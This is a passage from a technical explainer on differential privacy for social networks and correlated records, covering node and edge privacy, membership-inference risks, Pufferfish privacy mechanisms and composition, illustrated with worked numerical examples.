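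Aden-Ali and colleagues also give a projection that works for any calculation, not just totals. It draws a random limit for each person, somewhere between D and a higher number. If a newcomer takes one of Ann's places, everyone else is affected as if Ann had drawn a limit one lower, which was almost as likely. The newcomer therefore hardly changes the probabilities of which connections the projection keeps among the other people. The trimmed network stays secret, and any node-private algorithm for networks with limited connections can then run on it with the rest of the privacy budget.

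The higher number exceeds D by roughly ln(1/δ)/ε², ignoring constant factors. With ε = 0.5 and a δ of one in a million, the difference is about 55. The noise would have to allow for around 65 connections per person instead of ten, so the method suits larger limits or a larger ε.

An earlier method, by Jain, Smith and Wagaman, first runs a private test for people over the limit and publishes nothing if there are too many. Aden-Ali and colleagues compare it with random limits on a network where the members of one group all know each other and everyone else has a single contact. The earlier method publishes nothing unless the data holder allows for a number of connections comparable to the size of the group. The random limits drop some pairs within the group and keep all pairs outside it.

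### Two queens

Edge DP does not always keep a connection secret, even if that connection is the only thing the attacker wants to know. Hehir and colleagues show this with a hive that has two queens. Every other pair of insects cooperates independently, with probability a if the queens cooperate and a lower probability b if they don't. The data holder publishes the number of cooperating pairs with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, which satisfies edge DP.

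Suppose the hive has 1,000 insects, a is 10% and b is 5%. The number of cooperating pairs is then about 49,950 if the queens cooperate and about 24,975 if they don't. Chance moves each figure by a couple of hundred, and at ε = 0.5 the noise adds a standard deviation of 2.8. Anyone who sees the published count and knows how the hive works can tell whether the queens cooperate. Even ε = 0.01 wouldn't help, because the standard deviation of the noise would still be only 141. To hide the difference as well as ε = 0.5 hides a single connection, the noise would need a scale of about 50,000, roughly the larger of the two counts.

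The published count does satisfy the definition. As with the household, the limit holds for an attacker who already knows everything else, but that attacker doesn't need the count, because the other insects' behaviour already shows whether the queens cooperate. Hehir and colleagues describe comparing the two neighbouring networks as essentially meaningless to somebody who understands the hive, since only one of them is plausible.

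The example is extreme, but it contradicts a very common description of edge DP. Hay and his co-authors wrote in 2009 that an edge-private algorithm "protects individual edges from being disclosed", and Hehir and colleagues found versions of this claim in many influential papers since. More recent examples are *PriDyG*, which describes edge DP as a guarantee that nobody can reliably infer whether any single edge exists, and *GRAND* (Liu, Bi and Li, 2025), which describes it as preventing anyone from inferring the relation between two people. The claim is true when connections form independently of one another, but friendships rarely form that way.

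### One link that leads to many

In the 2011 paper that described the infected household, Kifer and Machanavajjhala also tested how a single link affects a network's later growth. They simulated networks that began as two communities, with and without one link between them. In one growth model, the networks that began with the link ended up, on average, with more links between the communities.

A data holder who published the number of links between the communities at ε = 0.5 would add noise with a standard deviation of 2.8. This noise would hide one link, but if the initial link had led to 100 others, it would not hide them all. An attacker who knew how the network grew could use the published count as evidence of the initial link. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the number of links varies from one network to another.

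The result also depends on how the network grows. In another model, the gap vanished because the network settles into a steady state that doesn't depend on how it started. The danger is therefore greatest in networks where early links have lasting effects, but a data holder usually can't tell from the finished network whether it is one of these.

### Traces left by the algorithm

The algorithm that publishes a network can also spread evidence about one connection, even if the other connections stay the same. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (Fatima, Limnios and colleagues, 2026) tests this on algorithms that publish a whole synthetic network under edge DP. The auditor knows the whole network except one target connection. The researchers generated 10,000 synthetic networks from the network with the connection and 10,000 from the network without it, then trained attacks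 to tell the two sets apart.

One algorithm applied randomised response to every possible pair of people. With some probability it recorded truthfully whether the two were linked, and otherwise it recorded the opposite. On the network of a karate club with 34 members, the attack that simply looked at the target pair proved an average ε of 0.93, when the promised ε was 1. After Fatima and colleagues deleted the target pair from the published network, the attacks found almost no information about that pair in the rest of the network.

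With randomised response, each pair's record affects only the output for that pair, but in a sparse network the output contains far more false connections than real ones. If the algorithm recorded each pair truthfully with probability 3/4, it would keep about 2,250 of the 3,000 real connections among the 1,000 people and add about 124,000 false ones.

The other algorithm, PrivGraph, avoids this by rebuilding the network from noisy summaries of its communities. At a promised ε of 5, an attack that looked at the target pair in the karate club proved an average ε of 0.25. A neural network attack on the surrounding connections, with the target pair removed, proved 0.19. The same attacks detected no leakage on an email network of 101 people, although Fatima and colleagues tested only 30 of its 745 connections.

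All of these figures are below the guaranteed ε, so the algorithms passed the audit. But the audit keeps every other connection fixed, which is the case edge DP covers. It doesn't measure how much an algorithm's output reveals about a real friendship through the friendships that grew out of it.

### Guessing a person's contacts

Fixed-graph DP does not protect the pattern of connections, which a trained model can reveal. Bobocea and Smith (2026), in *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent*, consider a messaging company that trains a model to predict which users are likely to talk to each other. The training examples are pairs of users who have talked, with data about their messages. An attacker could try to list Ann's contacts as follows.

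1. Pair Ann with every other user.
2. Ask the model how likely each pair is to talk.
3. Rank the pairs and guess that the people at the top are her contacts.

The attack may work because models often give higher scores to examples from their training data. Fixed-graph DP does not prevent it, since neighbouring datasets contain the same pairs and differ only in the content of the messages. The attack could succeed even if every message were the same public sentence.

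Node DP blocks the attack because a model trained on Ann's conversations must be nearly indistinguishable from one trained without Ann. Her scores therefore can't depend much on whom she talked to. The model can still learn that people in the same department often talk, and anyone can apply that rule to Ann, just as an insurer can apply a study of smokers to a smoker who never took part.

Node privacy rules out some products. Bobocea and Smith point out that no node-private model can reliably predict links from people's identities. *EdgeRefine* (2026) reports the same conflict under a weaker guarantee that protects single connections, and link prediction performed poorly in its experiments.

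Ganesh and colleagues had expected real attacks on their method to be unlikely. The method first selects emails, looking only at who wrote to whom, so that nobody appears in more than a set number. It then trains on them with a version of DP-SGD. Together, these steps break node DP only if the selection is correlated with the emails' contents, and the examples Ganesh and colleagues knew of were very fragile.

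The attack by Bobocea and Smith doesn't quite contradict this, because it applies to a model whose purpose is to learn the connections, whereas a spam filter learns only from the text. Bobocea and Smith describe the attack without running it. It is not known whether an attacker could exploit the unprotected selection behind a spam filter, so a company that chooses fixed-graph DP is relying on nobody finding such an attack.

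### Training with node DP

Bobocea and Smith's own algorithm does not need to rely on this. It trains on examples that each belong to a pair of people, and it uses the whole dataset at every step.

1. Compute the gradient for each example.
2. Spread each gradient over a longer list of numbers, so that no single number is large, and clip any that still exceed a limit. Mathematicians call the longer list a Kashin representation.
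3. For each position in the list, add up the values across all examples with the sorted method of Aden-Ali and colleagues, which ignores examples from people who have reached the limit D.
4. Add Gaussian noise to every total, convert the list back to its original length and update the model.

The sorted method works for values between 0 and 1, but gradients can be negative. Bobocea and Smith therefore add up the positive and negative values separately. Adding a person can only increase the size of each total, and by at most D times the clipping limit. Because the two increases have opposite effects on the combined total, it also changes by at most that much. Shifting all the values to make them positive would be simpler but would double the noise.

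They compared this algorithm with a version of Ganesh and colleagues' method on two tasks. The first was to predict from a Wikipedia user's comment whether the user voted for or against a candidate for administrator. The second was to sort Reddit comments into nine kinds, such as answers, jokes and disagreements.

| | Wikipedia votes | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 10,900 | about 54,000 |
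| Examples | about 160,000 | about 50,000 |
| Numbers in the model | 384 | 27,017 |
| Median connections per person | 4 | 1 |
| Most connections of any person | 1,260 | 176 |
| Limit D in the main comparison | 26 | 2 |
| Training time with node DP | 3 min 58 s | 5 h 18 min |
| Training time with fixed-graph DP | 11 s | 8 min 47 s |

Accuracy was almost the same under both guarantees on both tasks. On the Wikipedia votes, the node-private model was slightly better at ranking comments from likely opposition to likely support, but its probabilities were less accurate because they were not extreme enough. Some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

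Node DP therefore took much longer to run than fixed-graph DP, but lost little accuracy beyond what fixed-graph DP already loses. The gap in running time could be even wider than the table shows, because Bobocea and Smith tuned their own program for speed but didn't heavily optimise the fixed-graph one. However, they think faster node-private methods exist.

A low limit on connections per person worked best. With μ = 1 on the Wikipedia votes, the node-private model ranked comments best when the limit, D, was 4, although one user had 1,260 connections. Raising D lets the model learn more from active users, but the noise grows in proportion to D. Most people in both datasets have few connections, so a low limit discards little of their data.

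The algorithm is still far from being able to train a language model. On the Reddit task, it stores 65,536 numbers for each of about 42,000 examples at every step, which takes 11 gigabytes. With the same examples and a model of a billion parameters, storing a list twice as long as the gradient for each example would take more than 300 terabytes per step.

It also can't handle an email with several recipients, because the proof covers only examples that belong to two people. It can't yet use small random batches either. Bobocea and Smith chose D and other settings by looking at the private data, as many researchers do. Their guarantee covers each training run but not the choice of settings, so a company would have to choose them from public data or use part of its privacy budget on the choice.

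### Who ends up in the sample

The way people are selected for a network dataset can reveal who is in it, even before anyone trains a model. In contact tracing, investigators start with a few patients, then trace their contacts and the contacts of those contacts, a method called snowball sampling. Suppose they trace up to three contacts of each patient. An attacker who knows that Ann was among the first patients and has exactly three contacts can infer that all three are in the data.

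Being in such a sample can be sensitive, even if everything else about a person is public. *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks* gives the example of a social network that trains a model on users it has privately flagged as vulnerable. Learning that Ann was in the training data then reveals that the network considered her at risk. Being left out can be sensitive too. If a company trains a model on employees it has shortlisted for leadership, an employee who learns they weren't in the training data also learns that the company passed them over.

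In *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks*, Khosla (2026) tested membership inference on graph neural networks, which make predictions about a person from that person's data and their contacts' data. Khosla built the training networks either by snowball sampling or by choosing people at random, and varied which connections the attacker could include in a query.

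The models trained on snowball samples often did worse on new people, because snowball sampling tends to stay in a few parts of the network and picks well-connected people too often. When Khosla let queries include the connections between members and non-members, the models became more accurate on new people and the performance gap between members and non-members shrank, but the attacker's advantage sometimes rose and sometimes fell. A wide gap is a warning sign that a model trained on ordinary records leaks membership, but closing the gap in a model trained on network data may not reduce the leak.

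Khosla also shows that members and non-members of such a network aren't interchangeable, because the members' only known contacts are other people in the sample. So, as with other correlated data, a successful attack doesn't prove that ε is large.

### Epidemics, village ties and synthetic networks

Node DP is already practical for some network research that needs only a few statistics. In *Differentially Private Modeling of Disease Transmission within Human Contact Networks*, Hod, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested it on models of sexually transmitted disease, using data from ARTNet, a survey of HIV-related behaviour among men who have sex with men. Their method protects each person together with all his connections, because an attacker who learned a participant's partners could do serious harm.

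Their method first publishes noisy statistics, such as the number of partnerships between people of different ages. It then fits a statistical model of the network to these statistics, generates synthetic networks from the model and simulates an infection spreading through them. Everything after the noisy statistics is post-processing, so researchers can run as many simulations as they like without weakening the guarantee.

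Hod and colleagues simulated an infection loosely based on gonorrhoea, with and without a testing and treatment programme, at a stable prevalence of about 12% and 2%. The privacy noise added less variation to the results than the random generation of networks and the simulated epidemics did. Choosing the wrong kind of statistical model caused much larger errors, with or without privacy. So for reasonable values of ε, an epidemiologist has more to gain from a better model of the network than from a weaker privacy guarantee.

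A low limit on each person's connections would distort some other statistics. *Differential Privacy for Network Connectedness Indices* (Rutter, Liu and Rahimian, 2026) studies the average share of people's ties that lead outside their own group. Economists use this share to measure, for example, how many of poor people's friends are rich. Rich and poor people may differ in how many friends they have, and a low limit would remove part of that difference.

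These averages are also very sensitive to one person's data. If 100 poor households are each tied only to the same shopkeeper, relabelling the shopkeeper from poor to rich moves the average from 0 to 1. Adding or removing one tie can change an average over 100 households by at most 0.01.

Rutter and colleagues therefore randomise each person's label first, correct the average for the errors this introduces, and then add noise to hide single ties. Under their guarantee, edge-adjacent DP, two networks are neighbours if they differ in one person's label or in one tie. They tested it on 46 villages with 99 to 354 households each, measuring the share of ties that households from historically disadvantaged castes had outside their group. At ε = 8, the private figures closely followed the real differences between villages.

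That is a good result for researchers, but it gives the households weak protection. With an ε of 8, the presence or absence of one tie can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 3,000. For a household with ten ties, the limit on ε for its label and ties together is 88, which rules out almost nothing.

Researchers who don't yet know which statistics they will need might prefer a whole synthetic network. Suqing Liu and colleagues designed GRAND to publish one under node DP, and describe it as the first method to do so in a practical amount of computing time. GRAND assumes that each person has a hidden position and that the probability of two people connecting depends on their positions. If a large network formed this way, the published network follows nearly the same distribution as the original. If it formed differently, the synthetic network may be misleading, but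 the privacy guarantee still holds.

### The friendships Bob leaves behind

Node DP compares a network that includes Bob with the same network minus Bob and his connections, not with the network that would have existed if he had never joined.

Suppose Bob moves to a village and keeps introducing people to one another. The 50 people around him now have 220 friendships among themselves, and without him they would have had 20. The council publishes this count under node DP with ε = 0.5. Because nobody has more than ten friends, the noise has a scale of 20. If the council removes Bob from its data, the true count is still 220.

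Suppose somebody knows how Bob affects friendships in a village, but not whether he moved to this one. They expect a count of 220 friendships if he did and 20 if he didn't. A published figure of 225 is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely if he moved there as if he didn't. If the council's data cover everyone in the village, the figure also shows that Bob is in them. Refusing to take part wouldn't prevent somebody from inferring that he moved there, because the friendships that reveal it are between other people.

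## Guarantees that state their assumptions about correlation

Bob's arrival in the village changed 200 friendships between other people, and enough noise to hide his own ten friendships isn't enough to hide those. The council could add enough noise to cover 200, but another newcomer might have affected 400. *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Kifer and Machanavajjhala, 2011), the paper with the infected household, proved that no mechanism can limit inference for every possible correlation between records and still publish something useful.

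### The no-free-lunch theorem

The proof is short. For a secret with two possible answers, it runs roughly as follows.

1. A useful output must at least let readers tell some datasets apart. So there are two datasets, D₁ and D₂, and a set S of outputs, such that the output nearly always falls in S for D₁ and almost never for D₂.
2. Choose a secret that is true of D₁ and false of D₂.
3. Suppose that the data came about in a way that makes D₁ and D₂ equally likely and every other dataset impossible.
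4. An attacker who knows this starts at 50%, checks whether the output is in S, and is nearly always right about the secret.

The clinic's count at ε = 0.5 has noise of scale 2. Let D₁ be a register of 100 patients including Ann, and D₂ a register of 80 without her. The attacker guesses that Ann is a patient if the published figure is above 90. The guess is wrong only if the noise exceeds 10 in the wrong direction, which happens 0.3% of the time. Such a pair of registers is unusual but possible, for example if Ann's old practice closed and sent all 20 of its patients either to this clinic or to another one.

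Dwork's earlier theorem relied on an outside fact about the person, such as Terry Gross's height relative to the Lithuanian average. Here the attacker only needs to know how the records are correlated. The lecture slides *Privacy of Correlated Data & Relaxations of Differential Privacy* (Machanavajjhala, 2012) give the general result that nobody can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose and what the attacker knows. The theorem doesn't show that the damaging way of generating data is likely, so it isn't evidence that a particular release leaks.

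### Free-lunch privacy

The 2011 paper also defines the guarantee that would be left if a data holder refused to make any assumptions. Free-lunch privacy uses the same inequality as differential privacy but demands it for every pair of datasets, however much they differ:

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] for all D₁ and D₂

At ε = 0.5, someone who initially thinks a clinic is equally likely to be full or empty can then guess correctly at most 62% of the time. For a clinic with room for 1,000 patients, the Laplace noise on the count would need a scale of 2,000.

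A data holder who makes no assumptions about correlation can't settle for a much weaker guarantee. To limit inference about Ann under every possible correlation, the probability of any output must differ by at most a factor of e^ε between every dataset that includes her and every dataset that doesn't. The probabilities for any two datasets that include Ann are then within a factor of e^ε of those for the empty dataset, and so within e^(2ε) of each other.

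A limit on inference must therefore specify the correlations it allows for. Ordinary differential privacy falls outside the theorem only because, on the causal reading, it guarantees less than such a limit.

### Protecting a known group as one unit

The remedy that assumes least is to protect each group of people whose records might be correlated as if the group were one person. The data holder needs to know who belongs to each group, but not how their records are related. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (Song, Wang and Chaudhuri, 2016) uses a definition of group differential privacy in which neighbouring datasets differ in the records of one whole group.

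For households of ten, a count needs noise of scale 10/ε, the same as an ordinary mechanism run at ε/10. At ε = 0.5, this again limits the stranger who asked about Bob to 62% confidence. The noise then has a standard deviation of 28, which is about 0.3% of a city-wide total of 10,000 participants but makes a count for one address useless.

The group of correlated records can also be very large. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, point out that one contagious person could affect every record in a medical dataset, directly or through others. The group then includes everyone, and group privacy becomes free-lunch privacy. Song and colleagues describe the same problem for one person's activity, measured T times over a week. All the measurements are correlated, so group privacy adds noise with a scale of about T/ε, which obscures the result.

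Exact figures that the data holder has already published also make records depend on one another. Suppose a clinic has published the exact number of patients in each of three age groups and with each of three illnesses, and now wants to publish the nine counts for each combination of age group and illness. Changing Ann's illness would contradict the published totals unless other patients' records changed too. Machanavajjhala therefore compares datasets that all match the published totals and differ as little as possible. Between two such datasets, up to 2r or 2c counts (whichever is smaller) can change by one in a table with r rows and c columns. In the clinic's table, six counts can change instead of the two that replacing a single record would normally change, so the noise scale at ε = 0.5 rises from 4 to 12.

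The clinic can at least check this assumption, because it knows what it has published. But for more complicated totals, even deciding whether a calculation's result can differ between such datasets is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

### How strongly one record moves another

Group privacy covers the worst case, in which changing one record changes all the others as much as possible. In 2016, Liu and colleagues proposed dependent differential privacy, which aims to add less noise when the correlation is weaker. The data holder states L, the largest number of records that depend on one another, and the probabilistic relationship between them. Neighbouring datasets then differ in one record and in up to L − 1 others that change along with it.

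Their mechanism measures each pair of records with a dependence coefficient, ρ. It is 0 if the first record has no influence on the second, and 1 if the first determines the second completely. It can differ by direction: a celebrity who joins a social network brings in fans, but a fan doesn't bring in the celebrity. If a change to record j alone can change the published quantity by Δⱼ, the noise for protecting record i has the scale

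(Δᵢ + sum of ρᵢⱼ × Δⱼ over the other records j) / ε

and the mechanism uses the largest such scale for any record. No coefficient exceeds 1, so the noise is never more than group privacy would require.

The two-record example, in which ignoring the dependence raises the limit from ε to 1.5ε, shows where the coefficient comes from. Let the first record, A, be a random number between 0 and 1, and let the second be B = 0.5A + 0.5X, where X is an independent random number in the same range. The data holder publishes A + B with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, which would be the right scale if the records were independent.

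1. The sum A + B equals 1.5A + 0.5X.
2. For any fixed X, raising A from 0 to 1 raises the sum by 1.5.
3. With noise of scale 1/ε, a shift of 1.5 changes the probability density of any output by a factor of at most e^(1.5ε).
4. The attacker doesn't know X and averages over it. X has the same distribution whatever A is, so the average stays within the same factor.

Changing A can shift B by half of B's range, so the coefficient is 0.5. Noise of scale 1.5/ε is enough to restore the limit of ε, whereas group privacy requires 2/ε.

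Correlation doesn't always weaken the protection. If the data holder published A − B instead, which equals 0.5A − 0.5X, changing A would move the result by only 0.5, and ordinary noise would give a limit of 0.5ε. The formula ignores this cancellation when it adds up the coefficients, so it would still require a noise scale of 1.5/ε.

Setting the noise from pairwise coefficients can also result in too little noise. Suppose there are three records, each 0 or 1. Coin tosses decide the first two, and the third is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Any two of these records are independent, so every coefficient is 0, yet any two together determine the third. If the data holder publishes the total with the usual noise for ε = 0.5, a result below 0 is 1.86 times as likely when the first record is 0 as when it is 1, although the limit should be 1.65. The coefficients are therefore safe to use only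 when larger sets of records have no dependence beyond that between pairs.

### Pufferfish privacy

Kifer and Machanavajjhala's own answer to their theorem was a framework that makes the data holder write the assumptions down. They published it in 2012 and called it Pufferfish. The data holder specifies

- the secrets, which are statements such as "Ann's record is in the data" or "Bob has cancer"
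- the pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, such as "Ann's record is in the data" and "Ann's record is not in the data"
- a set of probability distributions that might have generated the data, each of which also stands for what some attacker might believe.

A mechanism M satisfies ε-Pufferfish privacy if, for every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂, every output t and every distribution θ in the set that allows both secrets,

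Pr[M(data) = t | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(data) = t | s₂, θ]

and the same with s₁ and s₂ swapped. In differential privacy the dataset is fixed and only the noise is random. Here the data are random as well, so the condition covers whatever the output reveals about Ann through other people's records. An attacker whose beliefs match one of the distributions can't multiply the odds between two paired secrets by more than e^ε. Hehir and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to a limit on tests: any attempt to tell the two secrets apart has a true positive rate of at most e^ε times its false positive rate. For the pair about Ann's presence, this is the limit on membership inference, and it holds under any correlations that the listed distributions contain.

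Ordinary differential privacy is a special case of Pufferfish privacy. Machanavajjhala's slides show that the two are equivalent when the secrets concern single records and the distributions are all those in which people join independently, each with their own probability. Hehir and colleagues show that they are also equivalent over all distributions, including those with correlated records, when each secret is a complete dataset and the paired secrets are neighbouring datasets. This version needs no assumptions about the distribution because it protects only the difference between two complete datasets, which matters little to an attacker who is unsure about everybody.

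### Noise that fits the distribution

Song and colleagues supplied the first general method for satisfying the framework, the Wasserstein mechanism. In their example, a data holder wants to publish how many of four people in close contact have flu. The assumed chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 cases are 10%, 15%, 50%, 15% and 10%. Learning whether Ann, one of the four, is ill changes these chances.

| Number of people with flu | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
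|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance if Ann is healthy | 20% | 22.5% | 50% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Chance if Ann is ill | 0% | 7.5% | 50% | 22.5% | 20% |

The mechanism measures how far probability must move to turn one row into the other. The lower row has 20% at four cases, but the upper row has only 7.5% at three, so at least 12.5% must move from two cases to four. No probability has to move further. The largest necessary move, here 2, is the Wasserstein distance that the method uses, and Laplace noise of scale 2/ε is enough. Ordinary differential privacy would add noise of scale 1/ε, and group privacy 4/ε.

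If the data holder lists several distributions, the mechanism uses the largest distance across all of them and all pairs of secrets. Song and colleagues proved that the mechanism never needs more noise than group privacy.

It can easily need just as much, though. Suppose Bob's nine relatives decide together whether to join a study, and their choice matches his only 51% of the time. If Bob takes part, the count is 10 with probability 51% and 1 otherwise. If he doesn't, it is 0 with probability 51% and 9 otherwise. Turning one distribution into the other means moving 2% of the probability from 0 to 10. The distance is therefore 10, the same as if the whole household always made the same choice, although the relatives' choice is hardly any evidence of Bob's.

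The Wasserstein mechanism also has to compute distances for all pairs of secrets, which *Attribute Privacy* (2020) describes as typically infeasible in practice.

### Markov quilts

Song and colleagues' other method, the Markov quilt mechanism, is faster but assumes that the data holder can draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of which records depend directly on which. Records far apart in the diagram usually reveal little about each other, so the mechanism needs only enough noise to hide the nearby records, plus some extra to account for the rest.

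Suppose a mechanism is meant to protect one house in a study that recruits along a street of 1,000 houses. Half of the houses take part, and each house makes the same choice as the one before it 75% of the time.

1. Pick two houses that cut it off from the rest of the street, for instance those five doors away on each side. These two are the quilt. Anyone who knew what they chose would learn nothing more about the protected house from the houses beyond them.
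2. Work out how much the protected house's choice changes the odds for the quilt. A house five doors away takes part with probability 51.6% if the protected house does and 48.4% if it doesn't, a ratio of 1.06. For both quilt houses together the ratio is at most 1.13, whose natural logarithm is 0.125.
3. Count the houses inside the quilt, including the protected one. There are nine.
4. Subtract the logarithm from ε and divide the count by the result. At ε = 0.5, the noise scale is 9/(0.5 − 0.125) = 24.

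The mechanism also tries other quilts and keeps the one that needs the least noise, which in the middle of this street is the one above. A quilt of the two next-door houses would not work, because its logarithm is 2.2, which exceeds the privacy parameter of 0.5. Noise of scale 24 has a standard deviation of 34, or about 7% of the 500 participating houses. Group privacy would treat the whole street as one unit and need noise of scale 2,000.

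Withholding records is an alternative to adding noise. *The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation* (Massny, Bitar and colleagues, 2026) studies a chain of yes-or-no records from which a person has asked for one to be removed, as European and Californian law allows, and works out which later records must also be withheld. In its example, a "yes" follows a "yes" 20% of the time and follows a "no" 1% of the time. The next record is therefore 20 times as likely to be a "yes" if the removed record was a "yes" than if it was a "no". The ratio falls to 4 two records after the removed one and to 1.56 three records after it. Because 1.56 is below e^0.5, withholding the next two records is enough at ε = 0.5.

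Withholding only the "yes" answers would fail, because every gap would reveal a "yes". Massny and colleagues proved that, if the algorithm decides about each record separately, the best strategy up to a certain point is to always withhold one of the two answers and sometimes withhold the other, which keeps the gaps ambiguous. After that point, the strategy publishes everything. Bob and his relatives are a harder case because, if the household always acts together, all nine of their records would have to be withheld.

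### One connection and the rest of the network

Hehir and colleagues used Pufferfish to find out when edge differential privacy keeps a single connection secret, as people often claim it does. The secrets are "these two people are connected" and "they are not". If all connections form independently, ε-edge DP limits inference about any one of them by exactly ε.

Otherwise, the answer depends on how much one connection changes the odds of everything else. Suppose there is a number α such that, for every possible state g of the rest of the network,

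Pr[rest = g | connected] ≤ e^α × Pr[rest = g | not connected]

and the same holds with the two conditions swapped. An edge-private mechanism then limits inference about the connection by ε + α. The proof repairs the step that failed for dependent records in general. The attacker adds up over all the states the rest of the network might be in. Switching from "connected" to "not connected" changes the weight of each state by a factor of at most e^α, and the probability of the output given that state by at most e^ε.

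Suppose one other pair of people has a 60% chance of being friends if Ann and Bob are friends, and a 40% chance if they are not. The factor is at most 1.5, so α is 0.41, and at ε = 0.5 the limit for Ann and Bob's friendship rises to 0.91. If ten other pairs shift in this way, independently of one another, the factors multiply, so α is 4.1 and the guarantee gives almost no protection.

This is how α becomes unbounded. In the hive with two queens, each of the other 499,499 pairs is twice as likely to cooperate if the queens do, so α is about 346,000, and it grows as the hive does. If the other insects cooperated only when the queens did, α would be infinite even in a small hive. When α is unbounded, a particular release may still not expose the connection, but ε alone doesn't guarantee that.

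Hehir and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify for many network models. They work it out for exponential random graph models, a common family in which a network's probability depends on weighted counts of its features, such as connections and triangles of mutual friends. For these models, α is small only if one connection can't change the weighted counts much. In a network of 1,000 people, one friendship can complete up to 998 triangles, so α is at least 50 even if each triangle adds only 0.1 to the logarithm of the odds.

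### Splitting the cost

Bai and colleagues combined these ideas into one formula that turns an ordinary ε into a limit on inference. Take the b records most closely tied to the secret, including the person's own. Let a(b) be the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which the secret can change the probability of all the remaining records. Any mechanism that is ε-differentially private for single records then satisfies Pufferfish privacy with

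b × ε + a(b)

The data holder may choose b, so the smallest value over all choices of b applies. Group privacy is the case where b covers everyone whose data are correlated and a(b) is 0. The result for networks is the case where b is 1 and a(b) is α. The Markov quilt calculation follows the same pattern.

For Bob and his nine relatives, the formula gives these limits when the data holder publishes the number of participants at ε = 0.5.

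| Chance that the relatives chose as Bob did | Limit with Bob alone (b = 1) | Limit with the whole household (b = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 0.5 | 5 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 5 |
| 99% | 5.1 | 5 |
| 100% | none | 5 |

When correlation is weak, accepting what the relatives reveal takes much less noise than hiding all ten people. In the 51% case, where the Wasserstein mechanism did poorly, Bob's limit is only 0.04 above ε. But the table gives limits only for Bob. Each relative always makes the same choice as the other eight, so b has to cover at least those nine people, and a relative's limit stays between 4.5 and 5 unless the data holder adds more noise.

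### When the assumed correlations are wrong

Someone has to supply the probabilities these guarantees rely on. The data holder can sometimes do this well for membership, because a research team knows whether it enrolled people by household. For diagnoses, friendships or movements, the probabilities are usually estimates, and estimating them from the private records would itself use part of the privacy budget.

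Song and colleagues note that real attackers may fall outside the set if it has too few distributions, but the output becomes useless if it has too many. They also proved that small errors weaken the guarantee by a limited amount. If the attacker's probability for each dataset, given each secret, is within a factor of 2 of one of the assumed distributions, the limit on the odds gets worse by a factor of at most 4. Bai and colleagues allow for errors in advance, so a(b) goes up by about 0.41 if the probabilities for the remaining records may be off by 20% either way.

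Suppose the data holder for the street of 1,000 houses assumed that neighbours make the same choice 75% of the time, but the true figure is 90%. Over so many houses, a modest error at each step makes the assumed and true probabilities of a whole dataset differ enormously, so the theorem of Song and colleagues gives no useful limit. The formula of Bai and colleagues depends only on the houses around the protected one, and with noise of scale 24 it still gives a limit of 1.2, where the data holder intended 0.5. An undecided attacker could become at most 77% sure that a house took part, compared with the 62% that the data holder promised.

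Computing the noise is another obstacle. *Correlated-Sequence Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that, for streams of measurements, scaling up the sensitivity makes the noise grow roughly in proportion to the length of the stream. It describes calibration under Pufferfish as NP-hard even for modest problems, which limits current implementations to very small releases. That seems too harsh for chains such as the street, where the calculation takes a few lines, but it is fair for data with no simple structure.

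Assumptions about attackers can also reduce the noise needed, but correlations are dangerous there too. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (Desfontaines, Krahmer and colleagues, 2019) considers a referendum with more than ten million voters. No realistic attacker knows over 99% of the votes, and the 100,000 unknown ones hide any single voter about as well as noise would, so the exact result can be private. But if all the records in a dataset lie close to either +1 or −1, and the attacker doesn't know which, an exact average reveals roughly every record. As with the stranger who asked about Bob, an attacker who knows less beforehand learns more from the result. The paper shows that an earlier definition meant to avoid this problem fails on duplicated records, much as the causal test did on records that appear three times. Publishing the entire database satisfies that definition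 with ε = 0.

### Whether the guarantees add up

Unlike differential privacy, Pufferfish privacy doesn't compose in general, and its protection can fail completely when releases are combined. Bai and colleagues give an example that applies to three people, say Ann, Bob and Carol, who each flip a fair coin to decide whether to join a study. With probability one half, the mechanism publishes whether Bob and Carol each made the same choice as Ann. Otherwise, it publishes whether the number of participants is odd or even.

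Either output leaves the chance that any particular person took part at 50%, so one release satisfies Pufferfish privacy with ε = 0. But an attacker who sees both kinds of output can work out all three choices, which takes three runs on average if the data holder keeps running the mechanism. The mechanism is not differentially private, since its only randomness is the choice of what to publish. Its protection relied on the attacker's uncertainty about the three choices, which the first output reduced.

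Less contrived mechanisms can fail more gradually. Suppose Bob's sister has a 10% chance of an infection if Bob has it and a 1% chance if he doesn't, and a laboratory publishes her test result, 0 or 1, with Laplace noise of scale 1. One release multiplies the odds that Bob is infected by at most 1.15. Adding up the epsilons of ten such releases would suggest a factor of at most 4.1, but the real factor can reach almost 10. The noise in a single release hides the sister's result, but ten releases average out most of the noise, so an attacker can infer almost as much about Bob as from her exact result.

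Zhang, Malin and colleagues proved in *Differential Confounding Privacy and Inverse Composition* (2024) that this is a general problem. They consider secrets that are not records, such as a driver's accident risk, which an insurer might infer from published traffic maps. Even if the noise in each release is independent, the outputs are not independent once the secret is fixed, because they come from the same data. Combined releases still satisfy the definition for some ε and δ, but these may be too large to guarantee any protection. Adding up the ε and δ of each release generally doesn't bound the combined loss, and even the most exact accounting rules from differential privacy underestimate it.

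Zhang and colleagues propose a method that computes the best inference an attacker could draw from all the outputs together, then designs the next release to keep that inference within a chosen limit. For the case they study, this reduces to a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. The method still needs a distribution that relates the secret to the data.

Bai and colleagues proved that for the Pufferfish epsilons of a collection of mechanisms to add up, and to keep adding up after post-processing, the mechanisms must satisfy inequalities of the same form as those in differential privacy. A data holder who wants a limit on inference that still holds after repeated use therefore ends up with a differentially private mechanism anyway, usually with a smaller ε.

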